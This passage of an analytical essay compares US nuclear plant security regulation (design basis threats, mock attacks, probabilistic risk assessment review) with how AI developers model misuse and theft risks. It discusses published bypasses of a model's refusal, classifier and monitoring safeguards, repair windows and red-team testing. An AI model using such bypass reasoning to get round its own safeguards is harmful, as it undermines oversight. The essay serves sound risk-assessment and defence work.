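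"Other person" could be read to cover terrorists, but the NRC did not use the exclusion that way when it revised the DBT after the attacks of September 2001. It argued that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to defeat every threat, and gave attacks from the air as an example. The government is responsible for defending against anything stronger than the DBT. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) states that the NRC has never required defences against jets or drones. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security.

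### How the NRC sets and revises the threat

NRC's *Threat Assessment* explains that NRC staff follow intelligence from other agencies and report to the commissioners every 12 months on whether the two DBTs are still realistic. The first DBT for power plants dates from the late 1970s. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003 it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and made the vehicle bomb larger. Congress has since required the NRC to consider 12 factors in any revision, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

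GAO found the 2003 revision generally logical but criticised how the NRC settled the details. NRC staff had based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They also reasoned that several cells, like those of September 2001, would not necessarily all attack one plant. That reasoning rests on a judgement about what terrorists are likely to do. Setting a DBT therefore still involves such judgements, but only once, when deciding which attackers to include, and nobody has to state them as a probability.

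The nuclear industry objected to some of the weapons in the draft design basis threat, partly because defending against them would cost too much, and NRC staff removed some weapons. The commissioners also left out two weapons that staff believed terrorists could plausibly use. They had no written criteria for what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defeat. NRC officials said the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process made it look as if the design basis threat depended on what the industry considered feasible. The industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

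The two fuel factories show how much a DBT depends on who sets it. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons sites, has its own DBT. Thieves would presumably want the uranium equally at either kind of site, but according to POGO's *GAO Report*, a statement from the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, the factories were preparing for about half as many attackers as weapons sites that held the same material.

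### Testing the defence with mock attacks

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. According to the NRC, inspectors in the current programme first spend a week at the plant studying its defences and writing an attack scenario. The mock attackers then rehearse while the owner prepares and challenges anything in the scenario that seems unrealistic or exceeds the DBT. When the inspectors return, the two sides fight with laser equipment and blank ammunition. The attackers win if they simulate destroying or disabling everything in a target set. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

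NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Two failures in 33 is about 6%, but with so few exercises the 95% interval is about 1% to 20%. According to Lyman, mock attackers in an earlier programme had beaten 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand.

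Using the 6% as a branch probability requires some caution. Plants get weeks of notice before an exercise, which they wouldn't get before a real attack, and GAO saw one exercise in which guards may have learned part of the attack plan. A single pass is also weak evidence that a particular plant is secure, since a plant that would lose one in five such attacks would still pass 80% of the time.

When a plant fails, the NRC rates how serious the deficiency is and checks that the owner corrects it. It can respond to serious or repeated problems with extra inspections and, as a last resort, order the plant to shut down. The public learns whether a security finding was more than minor, but not what was wrong.

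### What changed in 2026

These tests will become less independent. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' April decision that the agency will stop running its own mock attacks after the current three-year inspection cycle and will observe one run by the plant's owner. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the change will come after 2028 and that the NRC will still choose the target. Inspectors will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that the labels had encouraged both sides to focus on winning instead of learning, and that owners' knowledge of their plants would make the scenarios more realistic.

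Lyman argues that owners will be able to tilt the exercises in their favour. He also doubts that the change is legal, because a law Congress passed in 2005 requires the NRC to run the tests. The NRC's staff had described three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by the agency. None of them applies when the agency observes an exercise run by the owner. The staff also reported that mock attacks were still exposing weaknesses that nobody could see in the written security plans. Without the labels, the public will lose its only regular count of how often plants fail against the specified attacker.

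In June the NRC proposed wider changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and some could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them if the commissioners approve. Guards would have two tactical drills a year instead of four, and would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the NRC's announcement that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies.

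The proposal would also let owners define a successful defence differently. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the alternative, they would have to prevent a release of radioactivity above set dose limits. Lyman objects that attackers could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The DBT would remain in place, so someone who compared only the specified attackers before and after the change would see no difference.

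The NRC had planned to finalize this rule on 23 November 2026, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) schedule, but in July it extended the public comment period. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that a licensing rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the same presidential order.

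### Multiplying interruption by neutralisation

Security engineers summarise how well a site would do against the DBT in one formula. Huning and Harrison (2021), in *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, give it as

P(effective defence) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Interruption means guards detect the attackers early enough to reach them before they finish. Neutralisation means the guards then stop them. Analysts estimate both from simulations and exercises.

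Whether responders can interrupt an attack depends on timing. If attackers need 12 minutes to get from the fence to their target and guards need 4 minutes to respond, an alarm in the first 8 minutes is early enough. If the plant relies on police who need 20 minutes, even an alarm at the fence comes too late. Walls and doors that add 15 minutes would bring the attackers' time to 27 minutes, so the police could arrive in time if the alarm came in the first 7. Relying on police therefore suits new reactors with strong built-in barriers better than old ones.

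The formula is a short event tree, so the second factor must be the probability of neutralisation given that interruption has happened. An insider who can disable both alarms and radios would make both steps harder for the defence. Suppose one attack in ten has such help:

| | Interruption | Neutralisation, given interruption | Effective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insider (90% of attacks) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
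| Insider (10% of attacks) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Across all attacks, the defence works 0.9 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 79% of the time. Averaging each column first and then multiplying would give 0.905 × 0.85 ≈ 77%. Ignoring the shared cause makes this defence look slightly worse than it is because it works only if both steps succeed, whereas an attacker on the hosted assistant succeeds only if every safeguard fails.

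The 2-point error matters much less than the 20% in the bottom row. The DBT includes insider help, so the plant has to defeat an attacker who has it, and it usually can't. A reader who saw only the 79% average would miss this. Attackers choose whether to recruit an insider, and they have good reason to if it raises their chance of success from about 15% to 80%.

### Whether security needs a full risk assessment

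In the late 2000s, Congress told the agency that runs the nuclear weapons sites to ask the National Academies whether PRA would improve their security. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) advised against using PRA to design that security "at this time". Its main reason was that there was no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies attackers might use, or the probability that each would succeed.

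The 2008 review of the bioterrorism model objected to treating terrorists' choices as random events. A design basis threat (DBT) removes part of that problem by specifying the attacker in advance. But the 2011 committee also doubted the probabilities of success, which the formula for an effective defence multiplies. A DBT does not provide those probabilities, so someone still has to test the defence to estimate them.

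The committee did want the sites to keep some techniques associated with PRA, including a structured analysis of the whole security system. It listed the handling of interactions and dependencies among security measures as one of three main shortcomings in the existing approach. It also told the sites to consider a range of attackers' aims, abilities and tactics, to track what information attackers could obtain, and to use creative methods to invent new scenarios. These recommendations address the DBT's weakness that a site may become very good at defeating one familiar attack.

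Huning and Harrison make a stronger case for PRA. Security is a large part of a nuclear plant's operating cost, and they argue that a full assessment could show owners which areas contribute least to the risk and so need less protection. It could also help designers of small reactors justify lighter security. They point out that an analyst using a DBT largely skips the question of what can go wrong, because someone has already chosen the scenarios. The analyst could fill that gap by starting from a release of radioactivity and working backwards to every set of actions that could cause it. An event tree linked to a simulation could then model the attack as each side reacts.

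Even so, they think a full security PRA is unlikely. Attacks are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency reliably, and attackers, unlike storms and earthquakes, learn from earlier attacks. Analysts would also have to connect the security model to the plant's safety model, and anyone working on the combined model would need access to secret information.

The two reports therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both support using PRA methods to find scenarios and dependencies, and neither claims that the number of attacks per year can be estimated reliably. The Oak Ridge report is more optimistic about estimating the probabilities of events after an attack begins, which seems reasonable for a site that can rehearse an attack with real people. Rehearsing attacks on an AI model costs a developer far less than staging a mock attack costs a plant owner.

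### The attackers that AI companies specify

AI companies already name attackers, but mostly for two separate purposes: to prevent theft of a model's weights and to prevent misuse of the model through the company's own products. These purposes resemble those of the two nuclear DBTs.

The usual reference for theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation.

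| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking unit, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

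Each class has a matching security level. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in class 3 but not those in class 4. This system is very close to a DBT, and more open than the NRC's because RAND publishes the numbers. SaferAI's ransomware gang, with about ten people and about $1 million, has the resources of class 3.

For misuse, companies describe attackers more loosely. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets one threshold at a model that could help novices with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one at a model that could help experts develop new ones. These descriptions specify the attacker's skill but not their money, time or number of accounts, so two red teams could assume very different attackers and both claim to have tested against a novice. Clymer and colleagues' safety case comes closer to a DBT because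 it sets a limit of $30,000 and a minimum of two weeks' work.

### Who sets the threat, tests the defence and responds to failure

AI companies mostly set their own design basis threat, whereas in American nuclear security a regulator sets it and companies lobby to weaken it. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but not states that specifically targeted the company. In May 2025, shortly before first applying the standard, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. It may have had good reasons, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But GAO had criticised the NRC for decisions that looked similar, and the NRC at least has a separate staff whose original advice auditors could compare with the result. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state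 which attackers their security should stop. They must include insiders and outside groups without state backing, but can choose whether to include others.

AI companies also control most of the testing of their models. Anthropic hired the outside testers who spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, though the UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. In a nuclear exercise, both sides know beforehand what counts as a win for the attackers. The researcher and Anthropic had no such agreement, which led to the argument over whether someone had bypassed Fable 5 soon after its release. Testing at American nuclear plants will become more like AI testing after 2028, when owners run their own mock attacks.

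A failed test has clearer consequences for a nuclear plant than for an AI developer. The NRC can keep inspecting a plant until the owner corrects the weakness, or shut the plant down. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic judged how serious the bypass was and designed the fix. The US government can restrict a model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in 2026, but no public US rule specifies an attacker whose success in a test would trigger a restriction.

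The largest gap concerns attackers stronger than the specified one. The nuclear design basis threat excludes foreign governments because the armed forces defend the country's territory whether or not it contains a reactor. An AI company that excludes hostile states from its plans hasn't handed that defense to anyone else. Nevo and colleagues concluded that securing weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Until weights are that secure, an event tree for a valuable model should include a path on which a state steals them, since the theft would remove all three of the hosted assistant's safeguards.

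### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

People who misuse an AI model can work from anywhere and try again after failing, whereas attackers have to travel to a reactor and are usually killed or arrested if they fail. An AI developer therefore needs a design basis threat that specifies the attackers' hours, money, accounts and access to other AI models, which matter more than the number of people.

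Secrecy also protects an AI model less than it protects a nuclear plant, because attackers can practice on the model itself. Anyone with an account can test a hosted model's safeguards, and anyone with the weights can do so unobserved, whereas attackers can't rehearse an assault on a real reactor without attracting attention.

The NRC's pace would not suit AI either. Plants had until the end of October 2004, 37 months after the attacks of September 2001, to meet the DBT that followed those attacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A company could keep the same specified attacker for a year if it described the attacker's resources and left the choice of tools open, for example "$30,000 and any AI model available to the public on the day of the test". It would still have to repeat the test for each new model.

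The most serious difficulty with using a design basis threat (DBT) for AI is that copies of a model share weaknesses. A hundred reactors with unrelated weaknesses and a hundred products that an attacker could compromise through one shared flaw can both meet a requirement of 95% effectiveness. A DBT for a widely used model therefore needs an extra condition, such as "the attacker publishes the bypass, and the developer must remove it from every deployment within three days".

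One idea from the NRC's proposed rule carries over well to AI. The rule would exempt a plant from most physical security requirements if its owner could show that the specified attacker cannot cause a serious release, even with no guards or operators to intervene. A developer could try to show the same for a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, by removing all the safeguards and measuring whether the specified attacker gains anything. The developer would then no longer need to assume that refusal, the classifier and monitoring fail independently. But the argument would hold only until someone added the missing knowledge, and a downloaded model is easier to alter than a reactor.

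### Choosing an approach for each decision

A DBT suits yes-or-no decisions about rare and very harmful attacks. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a customer deciding which security standard to write into a contract, can ask whether the safeguards hold against a specified attacker. Both sides can check the answer with a test, without having to justify an estimate of the number of terrorists.

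A design basis threat can't show which of two risks is larger. Suppose a developer can halve the number of successful attacks in fraud or in biology, but not both. Its safeguards stop 90% of attempts in each. Fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $10,000, so fraud costs $1 million a year. One successful biological attack would cost $10 billion. Knowing that both defences are 90% effective, or that both passed a test, doesn't help the developer choose without an estimate of how often biological attacks will be attempted.

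A rough attack probability is enough to settle the question. The two expected losses are equal if someone attempts a biological attack once in 1,000 years, because 0.001 × 0.1 × $10 billion is also $1 million. If every expert consulted thinks attempts are more frequent than that, the biological safeguards come first, even if the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 50. If some estimates are above that rate and others are below it, the analysis hasn't settled which safeguards come first, and the developer should say so instead of averaging the estimates.

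Estimated frequencies work best where attacks are common and leave records, as with fraud, phishing and stolen accounts. They are also necessary for anything that depends on a total, such as an insurance premium, a limit on expected deaths per year, or SaferAI's yearly damage figures. A design basis threat could not replace those damage figures, although each of SaferAI's models already includes a class of attacker.

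For rare attacks, the two approaches work better together. The developer specifies an attacker, starts the event tree when that attacker begins, and estimates each later branch given what has already happened. The first row below is for an invented novice with $30,000 and three months, the second is for the same novice after someone has published a bypass, and the third is for a better-trained person with $300,000 and a year.

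| Attacker | Obtains a bypass | Monitoring misses it, given a bypass | Completes the attack, given both | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified novice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Novice with a published bypass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Stronger attacker | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

The developer can compare the 0.003 with a requirement, such as no more than 0.005, without knowing how many such novices exist. A government with better intelligence can supply that number later. With 10 such novices a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.03 a year, and with 100 it is 0.3.

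The second row adds the shared flaw. Once a bypass is public, the novices no longer succeed or fail independently at the first step, and the safeguards do not meet the requirement until the developer repairs them. Among 100 novices, the expected number of successes rises from 0.3 to 1 if they all start while the bypass works.

The third row tests the choice of attacker. The stronger attacker is about 19 times as likely to succeed as the novice, so if there is even one for every 18 novices, most of the risk comes from attackers the DBT leaves out. The developer may be unable to defeat a stronger attacker, so it doesn't have to specify one in the DBT. But it should publish the third row along with the first, so that a government can decide whether to take responsibility for that attacker or keep the model off the market.

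## Reviewing a developer's event tree

A regulator, customer or insurer who receives an AI developer's event tree has to decide whether to rely on its result. The task is much the same whether the tree starts from an estimated number of attacks or from a specified attacker, because the reviewer has to check the branch probabilities in both cases. Nuclear regulators have long experience of this work, and much of what they check concerns dependence.

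### What nuclear reviewers check

The main guidance for American reactors is the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200. Plant owners don't have to follow it, but NRC staff review a PRA in less depth if it follows the guide. The guide endorses, with some exceptions, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS).

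Under the guide, analysts must show how systems depend on one another during an accident, including through shared support such as electric power. They must include common-cause failures in the model and account for the chance that one human error makes another more likely. They can simplify the model, but not so far that it misses a dependence built into the plant.

The ASME/ANS standard also covers which parts belong in a common-cause group. It requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance, according to the NRC's analyst handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). But analysts have no guidance on how much weight to give each factor, for example when two similar pumps come from different manufacturers. They rely on experience, and reviewers of an AI developer's event tree will have to do the same.

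One example in the handbook has three backup diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing while running. Multiplying these chances gives about a 1 in 50,000 chance that all three fail, but shared causes add about 1 in 9,500. Once one generator has failed, the shared-cause figure rises to about 1 in 256, partly because only two more have to fail and partly because whatever broke the first may also break the others.

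The owner may then test the other two generators and find that they work. The NRC does not let its analysts lower the figure on that evidence, because the generators would nearly always pass such a test even if the higher figure were right. An AI developer can run a more informative test by taking a prompt that got past the model's refusal training and sending it unchanged through the classifier. The result shows whether the classifier stops that wording, but not whether it would stop the next variation.

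Reviewers also check what the analyst has left out. NRC staff positions on new reactor designs, published by Sandia National Laboratories, let a designer leave out some initiating events that happen less than once in a million reactor-years. One condition is that the core would stay safe unless at least two separate sets of safety equipment failed for reasons unrelated to the event. A developer who leaves out a rare kind of attack because two safeguards stand in its way should likewise have to show that the attack would not itself defeat both safeguards.

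Regulatory Guide 1.200 excludes sabotage and other malevolent acts from the human failures that a probabilistic risk assessment must cover. A reviewer of an AI event tree can use the guide's treatment of shared causes but needs another source for how to treat attackers.

### Who reviews the tree

Before NRC staff rely on a PRA, a peer review team examines its methods, assumptions and results, and walks through the plant to confirm that the model matches it. Under the NRC guide, reviewers should have done the kind of analysis they are checking, and nobody should review work that they or their direct supervisor performed or supervised. After the review, NRC staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the problems the team found.

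A PRA fails a requirement if it has a systematic omission, but not if it has only a few isolated mistakes. In both cases the owner must correct the problem or show that it doesn't affect the decision. By that standard, an AI tree with no conditional probabilities fails, but one badly chosen conditional probability only needs a correction.

Checking which safeguards are switched on in each product is the AI equivalent of walking through the plant. A tree with three safeguards, including account monitoring, does not describe another company's product that runs the same model without that monitoring.

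Jackson and colleagues report similar advice from their workshop. Participants thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit that developer. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. Participants also supported sharing general findings widely but sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. A reviewer can learn a lot about dependence from a diagram without any numbers, because a missing shared cause is visible in the structure.

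The guidance is unfinished even for reactors. In March 2022 the NRC issued an equivalent guide, for a two-year trial, covering reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. It reissued the guide in 2026, still for trial use, because some technical issues remained.

### What AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to model systemic risks, the large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Measure 3.3 of the code calls for "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are.

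California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the size of the harm but not the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

Both sets of rules therefore give a reviewer few requirements on dependence to enforce. A developer could multiply separate miss rates and defend the result as state of the art, since most current AI risk models also assume independence.

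*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A reviewer should ask for such a list before looking at the tree, because the list may contain attacks that the tree leaves out.

### Checking branches and shared causes

The reviewer should first check that the developer measured each branch probability on attempts that had got past the earlier safeguards. The developer should be able to name the test and say how many attempts reached that branch. If only eight attempts reached account monitoring, the estimate of its miss rate is very uncertain.

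Next, the developer should list what the safeguards have in common. For each shared item, the tree should include a separate event or a beta factor, or the developer should explain why it has neither. A tree can also count a shared cause twice. The NRC found that some of its models placed the same generators or pumps in several overlapping groups, which can overstate the risk. An AI tree would have the same problem if it included a gap in the misuse policy as a separate event and also counted failures from that gap in the beta factor.

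Some failures are only weakly linked. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events at reactors, only about 10% involved similar parts in more than one unit. Until better estimates are available, the NRC's analysts multiply the usual shared-failure figures by 0.1 when the parts are in different units. The 0.1 is specific to reactors, but the approach suits a safeguard such as account monitoring, which shares only a policy with the others. The event tree can give that safeguard a smaller chance of failing with the others, instead of treating it as a full member of the group or as independent.

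### Replacing products with bounds

A developer without a joint test can still state limits on the answer. If n safeguards have miss rates p₁ to pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The upper limit holds because any attempt that gets past every safeguard also gets past the best one. The lower limit is usually zero, but it can be higher when safeguards are weak. If two safeguards each miss 70% of attempts, each stops 30%. Together they stop at most 60%, so at least 40% of attempts get past both.

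For the hosted assistant, the limits are 0 and 100 successes a year. With unequal miss rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.0004 and the upper limit is 0.02, 50 times as high. Improving either of the two weaker safeguards would reduce the product, but it wouldn't lower the upper limit unless that safeguard's miss rate fell below 0.02.

Testing even two safeguards together can narrow the range. If 3% of attempts get past both refusal and the classifier, at most 3% can get past all three safeguards, so the assistant's upper limit falls from 100 successful attempts a year to 30.

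The chance that at least one of several alternative routes works is no lower than the best route's chance and no higher than the sum of all the chances. If two routes each work 20% of the time, the range is 20% to 40%. Assuming independence gives 36%, near the top of that range.

These limits are only as reliable as the miss rates. If the developer measured those rates on ordinary users' attempts, a determined attacker could exceed the upper limit.

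### Attackers, repairs and the threshold

The developer should rerun the tree with each proposed safeguard in place and show where attackers would go next. In the three-route example, assuming that well-informed attackers would stay on the repaired route halved the predicted number of successes. For a quick check, a reviewer can find the route with the best chance of success for a given amount of effort and assign every attacker to it.

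The reviewer should then vary the repair window. Two bypasses a year, each lasting 10 days, give the hosted assistant 55 successes. Windows of 5, 20 and 60 days give 27, 110 and 329. A developer that has never had to repair a bypass can't justify a single value, so the tree should show the whole range.

These changes matter only if they affect the decision. Suppose a regulator will approve the assistant if it expects no more than 25 successful misuse attempts a year. The table compares that limit with results from the earlier sections and lists the evidence that would support each result.

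| Case | Successes per year | Within the limit of 25? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | Yes | A large joint test in which about 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three safeguards |
| Beta of 0.1 | 11 | Yes | A joint test in which about 11 in 1,000 do |
| Reused bypass | 55 | No | Records of two bypasses a year and 10-day repairs |
| Reused bypass with a fivefold surge in attempts | 274 | No | Counts of attempts before and after people learn of a bypass |
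| Perfectly shared failure | 100 | No | None beyond the separate miss rates, because this is their upper limit |

The surge produces more successes than perfectly shared failure would because it breaks two assumptions behind the upper limit. The number of attempts is no longer 1,000 a year, and each safeguard misses every attempt that uses the bypass, not just 1 in 10.

The sum of the five results, 441, is meaningless. The rows for independence, a beta of 0.1 and perfect sharing are competing estimates of how often the safeguards miss the same attempt, so at most one can be right. The two bypass rows describe the same 20 days with different numbers of attempts.

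To combine a beta of 0.1 with the reused bypass, the developer has to split the year into days with a bypass and days without one. The assistant faces about 945 attempts on the 345 days without a bypass, and about 10 of them succeed. Adding the 55 successes from the other 20 days gives 65. This total still counts some successes twice if the joint test that produced the beta included attempts using the same bypass.

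On these figures, the reviewer should not approve the assistant as it stands. The total would fall to 25 if the developer repaired each bypass within about 2.6 days. If attempts rose fivefold, the developer would have to repair each bypass within about half a day to reach the same total. The reviewer could make approval conditional on a repair time, but should ask for a drill showing that the developer can meet it.

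The regulator also needs to say whether the limit applies to an average year or to nearly every year. With a 10-day window, a single bypass leads to 27 successes. If bypasses appear at random, averaging two a year, about 86% of years have at least one and so exceed the limit.

### Signs of a bad tree

The easiest fault to spot is a very small product of failure probabilities with no term for shared causes. Six safeguards that each miss 1 attempt in 10 appear to let through one in a million. If just 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all six, the true figure is about one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if shared causes are negligible, and a developer would need millions of attempts to test it directly.

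Sometimes the developer considered a shared cause but dropped the path as too rare. The NRC lets analysts leave out rare sequences only if including more of them would barely change the total. A reviewer can apply the same check to the developer's tree. If restoring one shared-cause path doubles the total, the developer cut too much.

Another reason for suspicion is a tree that uses the same attack rates after a new safeguard is added. Those rates may be right if attackers have no other route and do not know about the change, but the developer should have to argue that both conditions hold, especially when the tree is part of a case for buying the safeguard.

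A figure such as "the model refused 99% of prompts" is a sign that a branch rests on fixed test requests. The reviewer should ask how long the testers worked, whether they saw each refusal before trying again, and whether they could use other AI models. If no tester tried to adapt, the developer should either run a new test or show the result without that safeguard.

### Testing a tree without a record of disasters

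Insurers can compare a flood risk model with records of past floods. AI catastrophes have no such record, and Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with. Workshop participants suggested several partial checks.

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how much the result moves. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. The NRC expects analysts to vary key assumptions in logical combinations as well as one at a time, and the hosted assistant example shows why. In its joint test, the plausible rate of shared failure ran from about 5 to 20 per 1,000. When bypasses are left out, that whole range is within the limit of 25, so the rate seems not to matter. When they are included, the permitted repair window shrinks from about 3.7 days at the low end of the range to less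 than one day at the high end.

Participants also suggested checking whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. Analysts can measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which they could be added. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong.

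Comparing several models is a stronger check if they use different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field will need many models instead of one. If two models give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three repairs in the same order, a developer can still choose a repair.

Models that agree on the order can still disagree about whether a threshold is met. With the same correlation between the assistant's safeguards, the copula, parent-node and beta-factor models gave between 16 and 28 successes a year. If the limit were 25, whether the assistant passed would depend on the choice of model. Averaging the three results would hide this, so the reviewer should ask for a joint test instead.

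Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where analysts combine models by giving more weight to those with better predictive skill. Forecasters can measure that skill because they soon learn whether their predictions were right. Nobody has comparable results for AI catastrophes, so any weights given to models of them would mostly reflect opinion.

Partial validation tests one piece of a risk model at a time. Developers already run uplift studies, some of which measure how much better novice hackers do with unrestricted access to an AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such trials with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. The comparison can show how good the developer's other estimates are likely to be, which nobody would learn if the developer just replaced its estimate with the trial result. A repair drill can work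 the same way. The developer predicts how long a repair will take, and then an outside tester plants a harmless bypass without saying when.

A tree that passes these checks can soon be out of date. Workshop participants wanted developers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and to update the risk model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. The NRC requires holders of one newer type of reactor licence to upgrade their PRA every four years, which would be far too slow for a tree whose safeguards change several times a year.

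### When more detail makes the answer worse

Some of the workshop's advice counts against elaborate trees. Participants doubted that current data could support much more complexity, and Jackson and colleagues warn that detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Modelling dependence requires extra parameters, which can have the same effect.

Suppose an expert can estimate the chance of a whole attack to within a factor of two. The developer instead divides the attack into five steps and estimates the chance of each with the same accuracy. If all five errors go in the same direction, the product can be wrong by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. If the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. Dividing the attack into steps looks more careful but makes the estimate worse, unless the developer has better evidence about the steps than about the whole attack.

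This is a good reason to reject extra steps and large tables of correlations that nobody can fill in, but not to leave out shared causes. A beta factor adds one number, and the upper limit on joint failure adds none. If the developer can justify only a range, the reviewer can compare both ends with the threshold.

Simpler trees still leave out attacks that nobody thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current models may give only lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only some scenarios. If the risk estimate from such a tree exceeds the limit, the reviewer can reject the system without waiting for a more complete tree. An estimate below the limit does not justify approval until the developer has also put an upper bound on the risk from the attacks the tree leaves out.
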